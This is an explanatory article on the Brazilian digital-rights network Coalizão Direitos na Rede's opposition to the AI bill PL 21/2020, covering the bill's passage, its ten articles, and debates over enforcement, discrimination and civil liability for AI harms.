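# Coalizão Direitos na Rede's opposition to Brazil's AI bill PL 21/2020

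## The bill, its passage through the Chamber and the coalition that opposed it

PL 21/2020 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or "bill") was a Brazilian bill on artificial intelligence that Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced in February 2020. The Chamber of Deputies passed a rewritten version by a large majority in September 2021. That version had ten articles, most of them statements of principle. The Senate shelved the bill in December 2024, when it passed a different AI bill. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR, roughly "Rights in Network Coalition"), a network of Brazilian digital-rights organisations, was among the opponents of PL 21/2020. It argued that the text required too little of those who build and use AI, and that the Chamber was moving too fast.

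### The coalition

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) dates from July 2016, according to Idec, a consumer-protection institute that helped found it. CDR's *Manual CGI.br 2023* (2023), a guide to the elections for Brazil's internet steering committee, traces the network to Marco Civil Já!, a movement that campaigned for the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law that sets out the rights of internet users in Brazil and protects net neutrality. Because the law came two years before the coalition, the credit for it belongs to CDR's member organisations, and Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) also credited them when it wrote to the Senate about AI.

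Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) had already worked on the LGPD, Brazil's General Data Protection Law of 2018. Between 2018 and 2020 it spoke at public hearings, published analyses and ran a campaign called "Seus Dados São Você" ("Your data are you"). By its own account, CDR played a fundamental part in the passing of the law and the creation of the data protection authority. It came to the AI bill with experience of getting a technology law through Congress.

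The coalition had 51 member organisations in June 2022 and 56 a year later. They included consumer associations such as Idec and Proteste, research centres such as InternetLab, Data Privacy Brasil and ITS-Rio, the media-rights collective Intervozes, laboratories at the universities of São Paulo and Brasília, Transparência Brasil, and a hacker club. The network describes itself as horizontal, and individual members often do work in its name. Cynthia Picolo, the director of LAPIN, a policy laboratory in the network, sent the Senate the coalition's 2022 submission on AI.

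### How the bill moved

A bill in either chamber of Brazil's Congress has a rapporteur, a member who studies it and reports on it. The rapporteur may propose a full rewrite, called a substitute text (*substitutivo*), which the chamber then votes on in place of the original. Committees normally examine the bill first, but if the chamber approves a request for urgency, the plenary can vote without waiting for them to finish. If the bill passes, it goes to the other chamber for review, and if that chamber changes it, the first one decides whether to keep the changes.

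This last rule gives each chamber a reason to be first, and it probably explains much of the haste over PL 21/2020. Silva, Pita and Costa (2022), in *Perspectivas e tendências regulatórias da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, report that advisers to the Chamber's digital-economy caucus told them the Chamber sped up to overtake PL 872/2021, a more restrictive AI bill that Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo had filed in March 2021. The Senate had already put that bill on its plenary agenda without sending it through committees, and business had reacted badly. The three scholars are not neutral, because Marina Pita belongs to Intervozes, a CDR member, and the Brasília laboratory that co-published the chapter is also a member. But their account of the race comes from people who worked for the bill's supporters.

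Bismarck, of the centre-left PDT, had filed his bill on 4 February 2020. His version was already abstract, but it included one practical instrument, the impact report. According to TozziniFreire's *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian “Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2021), a law firm's note to clients, early drafts let federal, state and city authorities request these reports. They would have described an AI system's life cycle and the measures against risk in each phase, including those for security and privacy. The rapporteur, Luisa Canziani of the PTB, left the reports out of her substitute.

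The bill's official description also changed. In July 2021 the Chamber's records referred to "principles, rights and duties" for the use of AI, and by late September to "foundations, principles and guidelines" for its development and application. The description had no legal force, but the change reflected the bill's text, which had originally set out a limited system of duties that Canziani's version reduced further.

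The Chamber approved the bill on 29 September 2021. Digital Policy Alert, an online tracker of digital legislation, lists approval on both that date and 6 July, but the July entry is a mistake. The official summary of the July sitting, Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 06/07/2021* (2021), records the parties' positions on a request for urgency, not on the bill. Talíria Petrone, of the left-wing PSOL, used her turn to ask the Chamber's president to publish the agenda with proper notice.

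The Chamber's science and technology committee held a public hearing in which Bruno Bioni of Data Privacy Brasil, a CDR member, took part. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota Técnica* (2021) also commented on the bill, describing it as the legislative side of the national AI strategy that the government had adopted that April. On 23 September, CDR published a statement whose title objected to regulating AI in a rush. Canziani's substitute is dated 28 September, and the plenary voted the next day.

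At that sitting, the deputies also passed a cooking-gas subsidy, a ban on killing dogs and cats in animal-control centres and a job-placement priority for women who had suffered domestic violence. The debate summary in Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021* (2021) shows that opposition to the AI bill shrank during the day. Parties first stated their positions on a motion to take the bill off the agenda, and Canziani then presented her report. Leo de Brito, for the Workers' Party (PT), said that the text needed adjusting and argued for postponing the debate by one sitting. He later withdrew his party's delaying motions, and Bismarck thanked him from the floor.

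The substitute passed by 413 votes to 15. PSOL was the only party to oppose it, according to Congresso em Foco, a news site that covers Congress. The party objected more to the procedure than to the content, saying there had been too little discussion and too few hearings. The Rio Times reported that Petrone acknowledged the text had improved but wanted a debate as broad and long as the one on the Marco Civil, so that gaps would not surprise everyone once the law was in force.

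PT voted for the bill and then proposed two amendments, both of which were defeated. One would have required an impact study before anyone developed a high-risk AI system, with public access to the report. Accounts of the other differ. Congresso em Foco describes it as a way for users to take part in preventing discrimination by AI programs, while TozziniFreire describes diversity measures in public administration.

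### The ten articles

The text that the Câmara dos Deputados sent to the Senate is eleven pages long. CyberBRICS, a research group on digital policy, produced an English version, *Non-official Translation of the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Bill, n. 21/2020*.

Article 1 sets out the bill's purpose, which is to establish foundations and principles for AI in Brazil and guidelines for public authorities' action on it. Article 2 defines an AI system as a computational process that works from objectives set by humans and can, by processing data, "learn to perceive, interpret and interact with the external environment". Such a system produces predictions, recommendations, classifications or decisions. The article lists machine learning, logic-based and knowledge-based systems, and statistical methods as examples of AI techniques. It excludes automation that only follows pre-programmed parameters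 and cannot learn in this way.

The aims in Article 3 are mostly economic. They include scientific and technological development, competitiveness, productivity, a place for Brazil in global value chains, better public services, research and environmental protection. Article 4 adds fifteen "foundations", which include human rights, non-discrimination and data protection as well as free enterprise, freedom of business models and the encouragement of self-regulation. Self-regulation here means codes of conduct and good-practice guides written by companies or their associations. A closing paragraph allows these documents to serve as indications that a company complies with the law.

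Article 5 contains the principles, eight in all, and here the choice of verbs matters. Under "non-discrimination" the text calls for mitigating the possibility that someone uses a system to discriminate; it does not forbid the discrimination. "Pursuit of neutrality" is in so many words a recommendation that developers and operators try to find and reduce unlawful bias. Transparency is firmer, because people have a right to know three things:

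- that they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot;
- who operates it;
- the general criteria by which it works, if it could pose a considerable risk to fundamental rights.

Trade secrets limit that right. One of the remaining principles calls for economically feasible safety measures. Another calls for AI developers and operators to document their internal management and answer for results to the extent of their role in them. The last allows developers to train AI on copyrighted material as long as this does not interfere with the owner's normal exploitation of the work.

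Article 6, the core of the bill, is directed more at regulators than at companies. Authorities should write specific rules for AI "only when absolutely necessary" to ensure compliance with existing law, and should act sector by sector, through whichever body already oversees the field. Any intervention should be proportional to a system's concrete risks, which the regulator must weigh against the system's benefits and the risks of doing the same job without AI. Before issuing new rules, authorities must hold a public consultation and study the likely regulatory impact. They should use flexible methods for low-risk systems, and may request information about safety measures if they find the risk to be high, again subject to trade secrets.

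Article 6 also deals with liability, for which Brazilian law has two models. Under fault-based ("subjective") liability, an injured person must show that the defendant acted with intent or negligence. Under strict ("objective") liability, the defendant must compensate the harm it caused, whether or not it was at fault. Item VI of the article made fault-based liability the default for future rules on AI, with separate provisions for consumers and public services, and it became one of the most contested lines in the bill.

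Article 7 lists what governments at every level should promote, including investment in research, training for a changing labour market and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out products under relaxed rules and official supervision. Article 8 makes sectoral bodies responsible for applying the guidelines, under regulations from the federal executive. These bodies would recognise self-regulatory institutions, "establish rights, duties and responsibilities" and monitor how AI operators manage risk. Article 9 reserves legislation on AI for the federal level, which could have immediately affected a 2021 law in Ceará, Bismarck's home state, that required human supervision of all AI systems. Under Article 10, the law would have entered into force 90 days after publication.

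The bill prohibits no use of AI, sets no fines or other penalties, and creates no dedicated regulator. It names protection against abusive market practices only as a foundation and refers to the 2011 competition law, which already applied, although The Rio Times reported that the bill would forbid using AI for such practices. Other existing laws, including the LGPD and the consumer code, would also have continued to apply. Nearly everything specific to AI depended on Article 8 regulations that the executive had not yet written and that Article 6 discouraged it from writing.

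### What the sponsors wanted

According to Coalizão Direitos na Rede's 2022 summary, Bismarck originally justified the bill by arguing that AI had become so widespread that Brazil had to legislate on the rights and duties of those who develop and use it. The coalition agreed that Brazil needed a law, but objected to this bill and to how hurriedly the Chamber had passed it.

Canziani told the plenary that the technology keeps changing and that the bill did not seek to limit it. "We seek to build a principled law that promotes the use of technology", she said, with people at the centre of the debate. The lack of detailed duties was therefore deliberate. She said that her text took risk-based management from the European Union and its concepts of AI from the OECD, and warned that failing to approve it that day would hold back investment. The digital-economy caucus also presented the substitute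 as regulation meant to guide rather than restrict, so that it would not freeze future innovation.

Silva and colleagues take this as a sign that the main concern was legal certainty for business. They say Canziani became rapporteur because she chaired the caucus, and they note that the head of Google in Brazil opened the ceremony at which she became chair. But by their own account she took the chair in October 2021, after the vote, so the post cannot explain her appointment as rapporteur. The ceremony is still fair evidence that the caucus was close to the industry.

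In a later interview, Congresso em Foco's *Câmara quer nova abordagem para projeto de IA do Senado*, Canziani described the bill as the product of a moment of transition, before people were talking about generative AI.

### Arrival in the Senate

The Chamber approved the final text on 30 September 2021, but the Senate did not take it up at once. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020*, the official record of the bill's progress there, shows that on 22 November Senator Rodrigo Cunha requested that the science and technology committee examine the bill. Three days later the parliamentary caucus for entrepreneurship declared itself in favour of approval and asked the Senate's leadership to move the bill forward. The bill was formally read on 3 February 2022. The same day, the Senate's president joined it to two bills that had begun in the Senate: PL 5051/2019, a short statement of principles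 by Senator Styvenson Valentim, and PL 872/2021, which the Chamber had hurried to overtake. A commission of jurists was soon drafting a replacement for all three.

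## Whether a law of principles was enough

On 30 June 2022, nine months after the Chamber's vote, Coalizão Direitos na Rede sent the jurists' commission its objections to PL 21/2020. It warned that the bill could become a set of principles, aims and ethical parameters "without effective mechanisms" for putting them into practice. The bill's supporters agreed that it consisted mostly of principles, but thought this was right for a first law on AI. The two sides disagreed over how much such a law could help people whom AI systems might harm.

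According to *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a briefing for deputies by Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR), the network has followed the debate on AI regulation since 2020. Before the vote, it had already objected to haste. But the fullest surviving account of its reasons dates from 2022, and at least one of those reasons is newer than the vote, because CDR relied on an anti-racism convention that Brazil promulgated in January 2022.

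Other critics wrote detailed objections in 2021. They included Data Privacy Brasil, a CDR member, and a group of judges, lawyers and computer scientists at the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a private university and research institution outside the coalition. *Nota Técnica sobre o Projeto de Lei 21/2020* (Salomão, Leme and colleagues, 2022) sets out the FGV group's view, which the group had written up by about August 2021. Both notes address Bismarck's original sixteen-article bill, so not all of their criticisms apply to the ten-article version that the Chamber passed.

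### The speed of the vote

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) complained in June 2022 that the Chamber had left basic questions open in its hurry, and that a subject touching so many fields needed debate across disciplines, regions and sectors. It praised the commission's public hearings as a late recognition of this. Its *Open Letter* of 23 February 2022 had already asked for "due time, care and participation". The letter also criticised the commission for having no black or indigenous jurists.

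The FGV group's criticism carries more weight on this point because the group was friendlier to the bill. Salomão and colleagues thought Congress was right to take up the subject, but they judged the urgency procedure incompatible with the debate it needed, since experts had not reached even a minimal consensus. They pointed to the European Union, where 1,215 responses, 406 of them from citizens, had preceded the proposed AI Act. They asked for new consultations and a dedicated working group. Paulo Rená later addressed the jurists' commission for IRIS, a research institute on the internet and society that belongs to CDR. His presentation, *Inteligência artificial e regulação*, cited the government's own AI strategy against the Chamber. According to that strategy, regulation should leave enough time for interested parties to work out principles and good practices.

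The bill's supporters replied that the debate had matured during the first half of 2021, and there had certainly been some debate. Figueira, Garrote and Zanatta, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, a critical history of the bill, report that Canziani requested public hearings in May 2021. She invited academics as well as business groups such as Brasscom, which represents technology companies. Critics such as Bruno Bioni spoke too. (Rafael Zanatta, one of the historians, directs the research association of Bioni's organisation, Data Privacy Brasil.)

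The charge of haste is strongest against the final text, which was only a day old when the deputies passed it. Outsiders had far less chance to discuss that version. Data Privacy Brasil's note from the same month still proposes careful improvements to the AI impact report, which the final text had dropped.

### What the law would have covered

CDR also objected to Article 2, which defines an AI system and so sets the law's scope. It noted that specialists have no agreed definition, and wondered whether "artificial intelligence" was even the right term for a statute. It recognised the OECD's wording in the article but thought one addition, the requirement that a system can learn to perceive and interpret its external environment, was too broad and subjective for legal use. The original definition that Salomão and colleagues quote does not include this requirement, so it must have been added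 during the rewriting.

Companies could have argued that some of their systems fell outside Article 2's definition of AI. If a bank trained a credit-scoring model once and then left it unchanged, the model would have learned from data, but lawyers could dispute whether it can "learn to perceive" anything. Article 2 also lists logic-based systems among AI techniques, but programmers write many of these by hand as fixed rules, and the article's last paragraph excludes automation that only follows preset parameters.

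Critics disagreed on the remedy. Salomão and colleagues, writing about the original version, said that AI is a field of knowledge, like trigonometry, and that a law should regulate the tools people build with it. They proposed covering autonomous decision-making tools based on AI. In *Brazilian Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, IRIS's 2022 written submission, Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues defended much of what CDR disliked, including the open-ended list of techniques and the exclusion for automation that cannot learn.

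The IRIS researchers were troubled that the bill defined only one term, while the European proposal defined 44, including the parties who supply, import, operate and use a system. A law needs such definitions when it gives each party different duties, and the researchers took their absence as a sign of the bill's larger fault, its lack of rights and duties.

### Nothing to inspect

CDR argued that inspection matters only when there are obligations to check and consequences for breaching them. The Chamber had chosen a law of general guidelines, with no penalties and no specific obligations for companies, so an inspector would have nothing to check. Any AI regulator Congress later set up would be "born emptied of functions". If the law had contained specific obligations, measurable good practices and penalties, CDR continued, supervision would have become a legal necessity, and Congress could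 sensibly have discussed who should carry it out.

CDR's submission left open whether Brazil should create a new agency for AI. CDR questioned whether the country should keep creating an authority for each new technology, as it had done for data protection and as others were proposing for social media. But it also feared that the law would have no practical effect without a body with an independent budget.

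The argument is sound, but its premise is slightly overstated. The text that the Câmara dos Deputados approved contains a few obligations, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot, and Article 8 gives existing sectoral bodies substantive duties.

These bodies could have done little, however, until the federal executive issued regulations, which Article 6 discouraged. They could request information about safety measures only after finding a high risk, but they would often have needed that information to find the risk, and the bill set no penalty for refusing a request. Only a regulator with wide powers under its own statute could have got round this.

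Rená added that the bill did not even oblige companies to take self-regulation seriously. It encouraged codes of conduct but did not require anyone to adopt or follow one. He advised the commission to define concepts, guarantee rights and impose duties.

These criticisms applied less to Bismarck's original bill. Salomão and colleagues at FGV concluded that it was binding law, and more than a recommendation, because its ninth article listed duties for public and private bodies. But they thought it lacked clear responsibilities and penalties, and contrasted it with the European proposal, which provided for fines of up to €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. Data Privacy Brasil, a CDR member, was more critical in 2021, saying the original relied too much on principles and had too little binding force. Canziani's rewrite then removed the list of duties, so the text CDR opposed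 in 2022 was weaker than the one its member had criticized.

### Two clauses beside the data protection law

The LGPD also begins with principles, which makes it a fair standard for judging how the AI bill framed its own.

| | PL 21/2020, as the Chamber passed it | LGPD |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Mitigate the possibility of discriminatory, unlawful or abusive use (Article 5, III) | No processing for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes (Article 6, IX) |
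| Explanation | General criteria by which a system works, if it could pose a considerable risk to fundamental rights (Article 5, V) | Criteria and procedures behind an automated decision, on request (Article 20) |
| Review of a decision | No provision | On request, for decisions based solely on automated processing (Article 20) |
| Reach | AI systems, with or without personal data | Personal data only |

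The LGPD forbids discrimination, while the bill would only mitigate it, and the bill's clause on bias (Article 5, IV) is weaker still because it is only a recommendation. Silva and colleagues at IRIS argued that this wording could leave suppliers with no duty to avoid discriminatory uses of their systems, contrary to the Constitution and the Inter-American Convention against Racism. CDR relied on the same convention and wanted the law to require AI to be actively anti-racist. But it admitted that an abstract rule alone does little for the people who write and review code.

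Some critics objected to "neutrality" itself, the aim of Article 5, IV. Figueira and colleagues recount that at a commission hearing on 12 May 2022, the jurist Silvio Almeida gave the example of an AI system that selects students for public universities. If its designers measure quality by what white private schools teach, black applicants from public schools will lose out. Such a system could work as intended, and a company that checked it against the same standard might find no bias, so a firmer verb in Article 5 would not have solved this problem.

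The IRIS researchers went too far in calling the bill a regression from the LGPD on transparency. The bill named harmony with the LGPD as one of its foundations, so nobody would have lost the right to an explanation under Article 20. People would even have gained some transparency, because the bill's rules on chatbots and high-risk systems also covered software that uses no personal data.

The weakness appears in cases that Article 20 does not cover. When a bank employee rejects a loan application on a model's recommendation, the employee has made the final decision, so the bank can say that it was not "solely" automated. Under the bill, the applicant could at most have learned the general criteria the model used, and only if the model posed a considerable risk. The applicant would have had no right to the reasons for the refusal or to a review.

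Both the LGPD and the bill limit disclosure to protect trade secrets. But the LGPD lets the data protection authority audit a system for discrimination when a company withholds information for this reason, and the bill had no equivalent. CDR went further in 2022, saying that neither companies nor public bodies should use intellectual property to avoid transparency.

### The case for principles

The supporters' fullest statement is ABES's *Manifesto Multissetorial em Defesa do Marco Legal para a Inteligência Artificial*, which fifteen business associations signed in September 2021 in support of Canziani's substitute. ABES represents software companies. The other signatories included associations of retailers, delivery and ride-hailing platforms, and credit bureaus, which had a direct interest in rules on automated decisions.

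The associations argued that AI was developing too fast for a detailed statute and that people did not yet understand its real risks well enough. They wanted an "inaugural" law that regulators and later legislators could build on. The United States and Europe were still debating what to regulate, and had agreed only that regulation should depend on risk. Canziani used the same reasoning in her report, which Figueira and colleagues quote. She wrote that ignorance about a new technology can lead to excessive rules that discourage its use, so she rejected both outright bans and an advance list of high-risk systems.

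The associations also argued that regulators who already knew a sector were best placed to write any further rules for it, because they could judge each use of AI in context. Companies use AI to look for oil and to grow crops, often without personal data, and the associations thought rules written with privacy in mind would suit such uses badly. They considered Brazil's existing laws and institutions robust enough for enforcement without a new authority or special penalties, and added that public money was scarce.

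Some critics agreed with parts of this case. Data Privacy Brasil wanted a mixture of principles and detailed rules. It noted that detailed commands backed by state penalties had often proved insufficient, and that principles are useful for systems whose workings even experts cannot trace, until institutions are ready for more specific duties. CDR had doubts about creating more authorities. The FGV group favoured sectoral rules and cited an August 2020 resolution in which the National Council of Justice regulated AI in the courts without waiting for Congress. The example supports the associations' case for sectoral expertise, although the judiciary was regulating its own use of AI, which is easier than regulating an industry.

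### How far existing law reached

The associations' claim that existing law was enough is the weakest part of their manifesto. They cited the whole constitutional and legal order without showing how any particular law would address any particular harm. They also weakened the claim by insisting that AI extends far beyond personal data, because if it does, much of it falls outside the LGPD, the law that dealt most directly with automated decisions.

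CDR wrote that Brazilian law still offered adequate answers on transparency, and it treated the consumer code and the LGPD as the standard a new law should meet. But it found a gap in competition law. Pricing software can help rival companies coordinate their prices, and their managers may then say they knew nothing about it. CDR thought the competition statute was broad enough to cover such conduct, but that authorities needed objective criteria for applying it to algorithms.

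IRIS pointed to another gap, in Article 20 of the LGPD. It cited a policy paper in which Transparência Brasil and several other organisations found that government officials often use automated tools to support decisions, but that the decisions cannot generally be called entirely automated. The organisations warned that, on a literal reading of Article 20, "the right to review can almost never be claimed".

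Policing is an even clearer case, because the LGPD does not apply to data processing solely for public security. IRIS reported that facial recognition was spreading quickly in Brazilian public spaces for that purpose. The Constitution and the criminal law still applied, but a person misidentified by a system could not rely on Article 20 of the LGPD.

These gaps are visible in the statutes, so CDR and its allies have the stronger case that existing law was incomplete. Neither they nor the associations gave figures for how many people the gaps affected.

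### Duties before or after experience

Both sides accepted that much about AI was uncertain, but they drew opposite conclusions. The associations saw this as a reason to observe actual uses in each sector before imposing duties. Data Privacy Brasil responded with the precautionary principle from environmental law. Under the version adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying action against serious or irreversible damage. The organisation conceded that lawyers give the principle more than eleven meanings, but it could also point to the government's own AI strategy, which had endorsed precaution and called for analysis to identify high-risk uses.

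CDR recalled that businesses, above all advertisers, had resisted the 1990 consumer code and then adapted to it by opening customer service lines and giving better information about products. The comparison shows that companies can operate under duties they once opposed. It is weaker evidence about when to regulate, since legislators in 1990 had long experience of faulty goods and misleading advertisements, while those in 2021 had much less experience of AI.

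Waiting is easier to defend if someone is collecting evidence in the meantime, but the bill did little to ensure that anyone would. Canziani had removed the impact reports, the deputies had rejected the Workers' Party amendment on impact studies, and sectoral bodies could not have begun monitoring until the executive acted. Yet Article 6 required authorities to base any new rules on evidence. The companies that built and ran the systems would have held most of that evidence, and the bill gave them little reason to share it.

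## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

A person seeking compensation for harm from an AI system may need much the same evidence as a regulator: how the system works, what its makers tested and who was supervising it. How much the person must prove depends on the liability rule. Article 6, VI of PL 21/2020 made fault-based liability the default, which normally requires the injured person to prove intent or negligence. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) criticised the clause in its June 2022 submission, first for its effect on competition and then for its effect on injured people.

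### The default and its exceptions

In CyberBRICS's translation, the bill required rules on the liability of AI developers and operators to be based on fault "unless otherwise stipulated by law". The rules also had to consider how far each of these "agents" had taken part, what damage should be prevented or repaired, and how agents could show compliance through reasonable efforts in line with international standards and best market practices. The reference to market practices would have helped defendants, because a company could have offered evidence that it did what its competitors do to show that it was not negligent.

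It is unclear whom the clause would have bound. Article 6 instructs public authorities, but only a federal statute can change Brazil's civil liability rules, and Congress can always replace one ordinary statute with another. The clause would probably have mattered most to judges, as a sign that Congress had chosen fault-based liability for AI. CDR read it in much the same way, as a general rule.

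Paragraph 3 of the article made an exception for consumers. Agents would be liable to them regardless of fault, but only "within the limit of their effective participation in the harmful event", and in compliance with the Consumer Code. That code already imposed strict liability for defective products and services. It also makes everyone who contributed to the harm jointly liable, so a consumer can claim the full amount from any one company, which must then recover the others' shares. *Contribuição à Comissão de Juristas* (Picolo, Buarque and colleagues, 2022), a separate submission from CDR member LAPIN, pointed out that paragraph 3 added only the limit to existing law.

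Paragraph 4 would have made public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, liable for damage their agents caused to third parties. They could then recover the money from an individual who had acted with intent or negligence. Picolo and colleagues noted that this repeats Article 37 of the Constitution.

### The objections

CDR argued that a fault rule cannot properly protect people from the harms of AI, and that it would let developers cause damage without being held responsible. LAPIN explained that even the developers of a deep-learning system may struggle to understand its behaviour, so an outsider can hardly prove that a careless human caused a particular result. Sometimes nobody was careless, and the harm came from what the system had learned. LAPIN also gave the simpler example of a smart-home smoke detector that stays silent because of a software error. To prove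 the defect, the householder would need someone to analyse the code and how well it suited the hardware.

CDR's own wording was less careful. CDR complained that the regime made "the consumer" prove the damage suffered, but claimants have to do that under strict liability too. Paragraph 3 exempted consumers from proving fault, which CDR's section on liability does not discuss.

CDR's second objection was that a special rule might weaken people's existing protection. The Consumer Code can treat an AI system like any other product, and CDR saw no technical reason to treat it differently. Paragraph 3's limit on participation is the best evidence for this fear, although LAPIN raised that point, not CDR.

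CDR welcomed the references to competition law that Canziani had added to Article 4, but its third objection was that Article 6, VI could undermine them. If software fixed prices or drove out rivals, the owners and managers could plead that they were not at fault because the algorithm had decided. CDR took this defence seriously, since some systems can act without an explicit human order. It wanted objective criteria for infringements, and design restrictions to stop algorithms from behaving anticompetitively.

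This is the weakest of the three objections, because Brazil's 2011 competition law already holds companies responsible for infringements regardless of fault, and other laws would have taken precedence over Article 6, VI of the bill. The competition law does require proof of fault to penalise an individual manager, so a manager could try to blame the algorithm with or without the bill.

Brazilian courts have heard a version of this defence outside competition law. *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso* (Mulholland, 2026) describes a voice actor's claim that a São Paulo shopkeepers' association had used his voice in an advertising campaign without permission. The trial judge dismissed the claim on the ground that an AI tool had generated the voice. In October 2024 the appeal court annulled that judgment, holding that using a commercial AI tool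 does not by itself remove the user's responsibility, and ordered an expert comparison of the voices. This gave the actor a chance to prove his case, but he still could not see which recordings the tool's makers had used to train it, which was the problem CDR and LAPIN had described.

*Promoting irresponsible AI*, a commentary that the German political foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung published in February 2022, took the criticism to an international audience. It argued that an injured person would have to find a mistake by a specific agent in the system's life cycle and then prove that agent's fault. It said the clause went against Brazilian liability law, which often does not require such proof. But it did not mention paragraphs 3 and 4, which preserved strict liability in two of the areas where it matters most. It also overstated how far the clause departed from Brazilian law, since fault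 is the Civil Code's starting point too.

Not all the critics wanted strict liability in every case. André Lucas Fernandes, one of the two contacts for CDR's working group on AI, called the choice between fault-based and strict liability a mistaken dichotomy in *Nem subjetiva, nem objetiva* ("Neither fault-based nor strict", 2022). LAPIN also wanted the liability regime to depend on the case.

### Each agent for its own part

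The bill's supporters answer critics by pointing to Article 5, VII, which makes those who develop and operate AI responsible for its results "within the limits of their respective participation", considering the context and the technology available. This limit addresses a reasonable concern. A developer may sell one model to hundreds of businesses and have little control over how they use it, yet joint liability could make the developer pay for a customer's misuse.

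However, companies that are jointly liable can still divide the cost fairly among themselves afterwards. They have to work out the shares, and they bear the loss if one of them is bankrupt or out of reach. If each company is liable only for its own part in the harm, both problems fall on the injured person, who usually knows least about how the companies divided the work.

Picolo and colleagues also answered the argument that strict liability discourages innovation. They wrote that earlier technologies had spread despite strict liability and presumed fault because the market had absorbed the cost. They cited legal scholarship but gave no figures, and the history of other industries does not show how much a small AI company could absorb.

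### Three illustrations

The cases below are invented, and each assumes that PL 21/2020 had become law.

A bank might refuse a customer credit because it relied on a wrong score from a credit bureau, which had bought its model from a software company. Paragraph 3 would apply because Brazilian courts treat bank customers as consumers. The customer would have to prove her loss and connect it to the faulty score, but she would not have to prove negligence. Under the Consumer Code, the bank escapes liability if it proves that its service had no defect or that the customer or a third party was solely to blame. A judge may also shift more of the burden of proof to the bank.

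The critics are therefore wrong that victims must prove fault in this case, but their claim about weaker protection is reasonable. Under the Consumer Code alone, the customer could seek full compensation from the bank. Paragraph 3 would have let the bank argue that it owed only its own share and that she should pursue the other two companies for the rest. A judge might have rejected this argument, because the paragraph also required compliance with the Consumer Code, but the customer would have had to litigate a point that the code had already settled. Article 42 of the LGPD is closer to the code than to the bill. It makes organisations jointly liable if they controlled data processing that broke data protection law and were directly involved in the part that caused the harm.

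A Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung publication illustrates the "enormous burden" of proving fault with the example of police arresting the wrong person after a face-recognition match. There is good reason to worry about such arrests. Among the detentions in 2019 that followed a face-recognition match and had data on skin colour, 90% were of people with darker skin. But the example does not support the legal point, because Paragraph 4 and the Constitution make the state strictly liable. The person has to prove the arrest, the harm and the link between them, but not an officer's negligence or an error in the code. The state could still dispute whether the arrest was wrongful.

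The fault rule would matter if the person sued the company that supplied the software, for instance because the state was slow to pay. The LGPD would be of little help because it excludes public security. The person would have to prove the supplier's negligence or rely on Article 927 of the Civil Code, which imposes strict liability where an activity inherently creates a risk to other people's rights.

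A private employer's screening software rejects a job applicant, who suspects that it marks down people from her neighbourhood. She has bought nothing from the employer, so she is probably not a consumer, and the employer provides no public service. Article 6, VI therefore applies in full. She must prove her loss, its cause, and negligence by the employer or the software company. Either could respond that it followed the market's best practices.

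The critics are right about this case, although the applicant would have had a difficult claim even without the bill, because the Civil Code also requires fault by default. Her best argument would have been that automated screening is a risky activity under Article 927, which imposes liability without fault. With the bill in force, the employer could have replied that Congress had considered AI specifically and preferred fault. She could have countered that Article 927 fell under the bill's exception for laws that stipulate otherwise, but judges might have disagreed because its rule on risky activities is so general.

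Article 42 of the LGPD gives her a better option if the employer processed her data unlawfully, for example to discriminate against her. A judge may reverse the burden of proof if her allegation is plausible, she lacks the means to prove it, or proving it would be excessively burdensome. She may still have to prove fault under either the risky-activity rule or the LGPD, so the bill's default does the most harm in cases like hers.

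### What replaced the rule

The jurists' commission rejected a general fault rule. FGV's *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (2022) had already recommended something similar, a liability model based on an analysis of risk. The commission's December report, Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), proposed strict liability for high-risk and excessive-risk systems and presumed fault for all others, which means the defendant has to show that it was not negligent. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco used much of the commission's draft for PL 2338/2023, as Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024) records, but the senators rewrote the liability chapter before passing the bill in December 2024.

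| | PL 21/2020 | Jurists' draft, 2022 | Senate text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Fault, unless another law provides otherwise | Strict for high and excessive risk; presumed fault for the rest | Civil Code and special laws; the system's autonomy and risk and the type of agent help decide which regime applies |
| Consumers | Strict, but limited to each agent's participation | Consumer Code | Consumer Code |
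| Burden of proof | No special rule | Reversed for systems that are not high-risk | Reversed if the victim is in a weak position or the system makes proof excessively burdensome |
| Several agents | Each for its own part | Each for its own part in high-risk cases | Rules of the existing codes |

The jurists' draft met CDR's main objection almost completely. It listed recruitment as a high-risk use and made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, so the rejected job applicant would no longer have had to prove fault. But it kept PL 21/2020's idea that each company is liable only to the extent of its participation, so she might still have had to establish how much of the harm each company had caused.

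The Senate text is harder to judge. Mulholland, whom the commission heard in May 2022, considers it a serious retreat from the jurists' draft. She argues that the draft gave companies a reason to assess and document risks in advance, whereas the Senate text mostly restates existing law and leaves judges to set the standards case by case. She expects inconsistent rulings and thinks the change serves economic interests that oppose stricter liability.

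The Senate text does well on CDR's narrower objection, that a special rule could weaken existing protection. It has no special fault rule for AI and leaves the Consumer Code's joint liability intact. Mulholland regrets the loss of liability in proportion to each agent's contribution, but the existing joint liability rules are usually better for an injured person.

The text only partly answers the objection about proof. Under its Article 37, the judge "shall" reverse the burden of proof in the circumstances it describes, while under the LGPD the judge "may" do so. The reversal can also cover causation, which the victim would still have to prove under strict liability alone. Mulholland criticises the article for not defining how hard proof must be for the burden to be reversed, so people who can afford technical experts may find it easier to persuade a judge. The job applicant would have a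 better chance than under PL 21/2020, but she could not know before suing whether she would have to prove fault.

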